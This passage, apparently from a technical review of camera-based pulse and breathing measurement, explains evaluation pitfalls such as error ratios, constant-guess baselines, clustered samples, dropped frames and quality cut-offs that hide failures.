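| Model A | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Model B | 15 | 16 | 1 | 1.07 |

Model A is more accurate in both conditions, although model B seems almost unaffected by the change. Model A's error under the hard condition is about a quarter of model B's error under the easy one. Like DeepPhys in the living-room videos, model B has a low ratio because it had little accuracy to lose.

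This happens with real networks too. In the recordings by Oppelt and colleagues, PhysNet trained on the computer-generated faces of SCAMPS had an average error of 19.6 bpm from the front and 18.3 from the side, a ratio of 0.93. iBVPNet trained on PURE had errors of 1.9 and 2.5 bpm, a ratio of 1.3. Choosing the lower ratio would mean choosing PhysNet, whose error from the side was seven times as large. Ratios also exaggerate small losses. An error that rises from 0.2 to 0.6 bpm has tripled, but the increase is too small to matter.

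### Compared with always guessing the average

A robustness test needs a baseline program that ignores the video and always outputs 79 bpm, because such a program is perfectly robust without measuring anything. Masks, distance and darkness don't affect it, so its ratio is 1 as long as people's heart rates stay the same. If heart rates are normally distributed around 79 bpm with standard deviation $\sigma$, its mean absolute error is about $0.8\sigma$, or 9.6 bpm when $\sigma$ is 12 bpm.

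The Oulu team included this baseline by predicting 78.95 bpm, the typical heart rate of the five people they had used for tuning, for every window in four test sets. The next table compares the baseline with the best of seven pulse methods on each set, chosen after seeing the results.

| Test set | Best method (bpm) | Always 78.95 (bpm) |
|---|---|---|
| OMuSense-23 | 5.46 | 11.73 |
| COHFACE | 7.29 | 12.26 |
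| MAHNOB-HCI | 5.99 | 11.29 |
| StressID | 13.07 | 13.13 |

On StressID, the set with stressful tasks, the best method was no better than the constant guess. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.06 with the true heart rates, which shows the problem more clearly than the error does. The team used only five people from StressID, so another five might give a different result, but the same weakness appeared in the other sets. Depending on the method and the set, estimates were on average 6 to 34 bpm too high when the true rate was below 60, and 6 to 33 bpm too low when it was 90 or more, the range that a stress model using heart rate depends on.

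Breathing estimates did even worse. On COHFACE, always answering 12.52 breaths per minute gave an error of 2.83, lower than the error of any of the ten methods or any combination of them. Across the four sets, averaging the ten methods gave an error 13.5 per cent lower than that of the single method the team would have chosen in advance. The error fell because the averages stayed closer to the typical rate, but they didn't follow people's breathing any better.

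### How much 2,000 clips are worth

If a test includes 20 people with 100 clips each, it has 2,000 results, but they aren't independent. Someone with a beard or a poorly lit face may produce a large error in all 100. Let $k$ be the number of people, $m$ the number of clips from each, and $\rho$ the correlation between the errors in two clips of the same person. The number of independent clips that would carry the same information about the average error is

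$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k\,m}{1+(m-1)\,\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.3, the 2000 clips are equivalent to about 65 independent ones (2000 / 30.7). If single errors have a standard deviation of 6 bpm, the standard error of the average is 0.74 bpm. Treating all the clips as independent would understate it as 0.13 bpm.

Filming each person for longer barely raises the effective number of independent clips. With 200 clips per person, it rises from 65 to 66, and it can never exceed 67, which is the 20 people divided by the correlation of 0.3. Doubling the number of people doubles it to 130. The 12 test people in Chen and Nordling's study each provide about 23 clips in a two-minute recording and 70 in a six-minute one. At the same correlation, the clips from all 12 people are equivalent to 36 independent clips for the shorter recording and 39 for the longer one.

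The results of Liao and colleagues allow a rough estimate of this effect in practice. Their everyday test produced 68,307 valid readings from 101 people, with an average error of 3.59 bpm (95 per cent interval 3.33 to 3.88). Going by the spread of the errors, about 900 independent readings, a little over 1 per cent of the number collected, would give an interval of that width. This large reduction corresponds to a within-person correlation of only about 0.1, so 0.3 may be pessimistic for video from everyday life.

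Liao and colleagues calculated the interval correctly by bootstrapping over people, as the Oulu team did. The software draws people at random from the test group, so some may be drawn more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the error from all of their clips. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval.

The measured error also depends on whether each clip or each person counts equally. Liao and colleagues found an error of 3.59 bpm when each clip counted equally and 4.58 bpm when they first averaged within each person. The lower figure mostly reflects people whose clips often passed the quality check, and these people are probably easier to measure. The higher figure is the better guide for someone who wants to know how well the system will work for them.

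### How dropped frames flatter a system

Suppose someone faces the camera for 7 minutes of a 10-minute video and turns away for 3. The error is 2 bpm while they face the camera and 12 bpm while they are turned away, so the average error over the whole video is 5.0 bpm.

| Face detector | Coverage | Reported error (bpm) |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the face all the time | 100% | 5.0 |
| Loses it for 2 of the 3 turned minutes | 80% | 3.25 |
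| Loses it for all 3 turned minutes | 70% | 2.0 |

If researchers drop the frames without a detected face, a detector that misses many faces can still score well, because it is scored only on the frames where it found one. This is a concern for the side cameras in the study by Oppelt and colleagues.

Whole recordings and people can also be left out. Speth and colleagues removed poorly lit videos of people in masks. Chen and Nordling required a detected face in at least 80 per cent of the frames of each session, then filled the gaps by estimating where the face was. In the laboratory test by Liao and colleagues, one of 104 people sat far from the camera, and the software failed to find facial landmarks in 62.5 per cent of attempts. The system gave no valid reading for that person, so the average error covers only the other 103 people and leaves out the study's one clear failure from distance.

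Reporting coverage alongside the error makes such failures visible, but "coverage" has more than one meaning. *Optimize-at-Capture* (2026), a study of heart-rate monitoring in cars, uses it for the share of estimates within 5 bpm of the true rate. A system could score 90 per cent on that measure even if it gave an estimate only half the time.

### When a system should withhold its answer

A system that must decide when to withhold an answer needs a signal-quality score it can calculate without knowing the true heart rate. One such score compares the energy at possible heart rates with the energy at other frequencies. Another measures how closely each beat in the pulse wave resembles the average beat. Liao and colleagues found that the spread of their network's probabilities worked better than the two alternatives they tried.

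A cut-off on the score improves accuracy but reduces coverage, so a fair test shows the error at several levels of coverage. In this invented example, the system keeps the clips with the best scores.

| Coverage | Error, near (bpm) | Error, far (bpm) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 2.2 | 6.0 |
| 60% | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 40% | 1.6 | 2.0 |

Suppose one fixed cut-off accepts 80 per cent of the near clips but only 40 per cent of the far ones. The reported errors might be 2.2 bpm for near clips and 2.0 bpm for far ones, which would wrongly suggest that distance does not reduce accuracy. If 80 per cent of the far clips were accepted too, their error would be 6.0 bpm. Liao and colleagues saw a similar pattern outside the laboratory, where coverage (the share of clips accepted) fell but the error hardly rose.

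Their cut-off also affected skin-tone groups differently. They chose it so that the average percentage error stayed below 8 per cent in each group and differed by less than 3 points between groups. These rules limit the error but not how many readings are discarded, so people with the darkest skin were disadvantaged in large part by missing readings.

The Oulu team tested how well 11 such scores pick out bad readings and kept the five that pointed in the same direction for all five people in the tuning group. On new people, dropping the 30 per cent of windows with the worst combined score lowered the heart-rate error by 12 to 25 per cent more than dropping windows at random, so the score is useful for heart rate but far from perfect. For breathing, the gain was only 1 to 5 per cent, possibly because a ten-second window contains just one to three breaths.

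The scores also worked better in some new settings than in others. Compared with a plain average, using the scores to weight the seven pulse methods reduced the error on MAHNOB-HCI from 8.66 to 7.22 bpm but slightly increased it on COHFACE, from 7.14 to 7.32 bpm.

Agreement between methods was a poor sign of quality. Always choosing the method that agreed most with the others gave an error 22 per cent higher than averaging them all. A likely reason is that all the methods were biased towards 70 to 80 bpm, so they often agreed on a wrong value.

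Checking whether a network relies on skin also cannot replace measuring its error. Chen and Nordling used several techniques that map which parts of the picture influenced the pulse estimate. Within one person's recordings in one condition, the share of influence that fell on skin was essentially unrelated to the estimate's error. With the best technique, that share dropped from 79 per cent in moderate light to 18 per cent at about 40 lux. Movement increased the error far more than dim light did, but without a comparable drop in the share. A system that withheld estimates when the share was low would therefore reject many dim videos and accept many videos with movement that had larger errors.

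Some networks estimate their own uncertainty, and these estimates need checking too. If a model is well calibrated, its 80 per cent confidence ranges contain the true value about 80 per cent of the time. *Uncertainty-quantified Pulse Signal Recovery from Facial Video using Regularized Stochastic Interpolants* reports a small calibration error of 0.06 on PURE, a dataset in which the pulse is easy to read in most videos. *RF-BayesPhysNet* (2025) found an irregular, apparently wave-like relation between its network's uncertainty and its error. With such a relation, a stricter limit on uncertainty can remove accurate readings and keep inaccurate ones.

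The Oulu team, Liao and colleagues, and Chen and Nordling all tested their scores on varied recordings, but none deliberately varied the distance or the covered area. Adding these scores to the crossed design would require only a table of error against coverage for each of the eight combinations, with no extra filming.

When measuring stress, the missing readings may be the ones that matter most. In the laboratory test by Liao and colleagues, coverage was 78 per cent at rest but 62 per cent after exercise. If talking, fidgeting and a fast pulse under stress have the same effect, a monitor will produce the fewest readings when people are stressed, and its average reading will understate their stress. A team can check for this by reporting coverage separately for stressed and calm periods.
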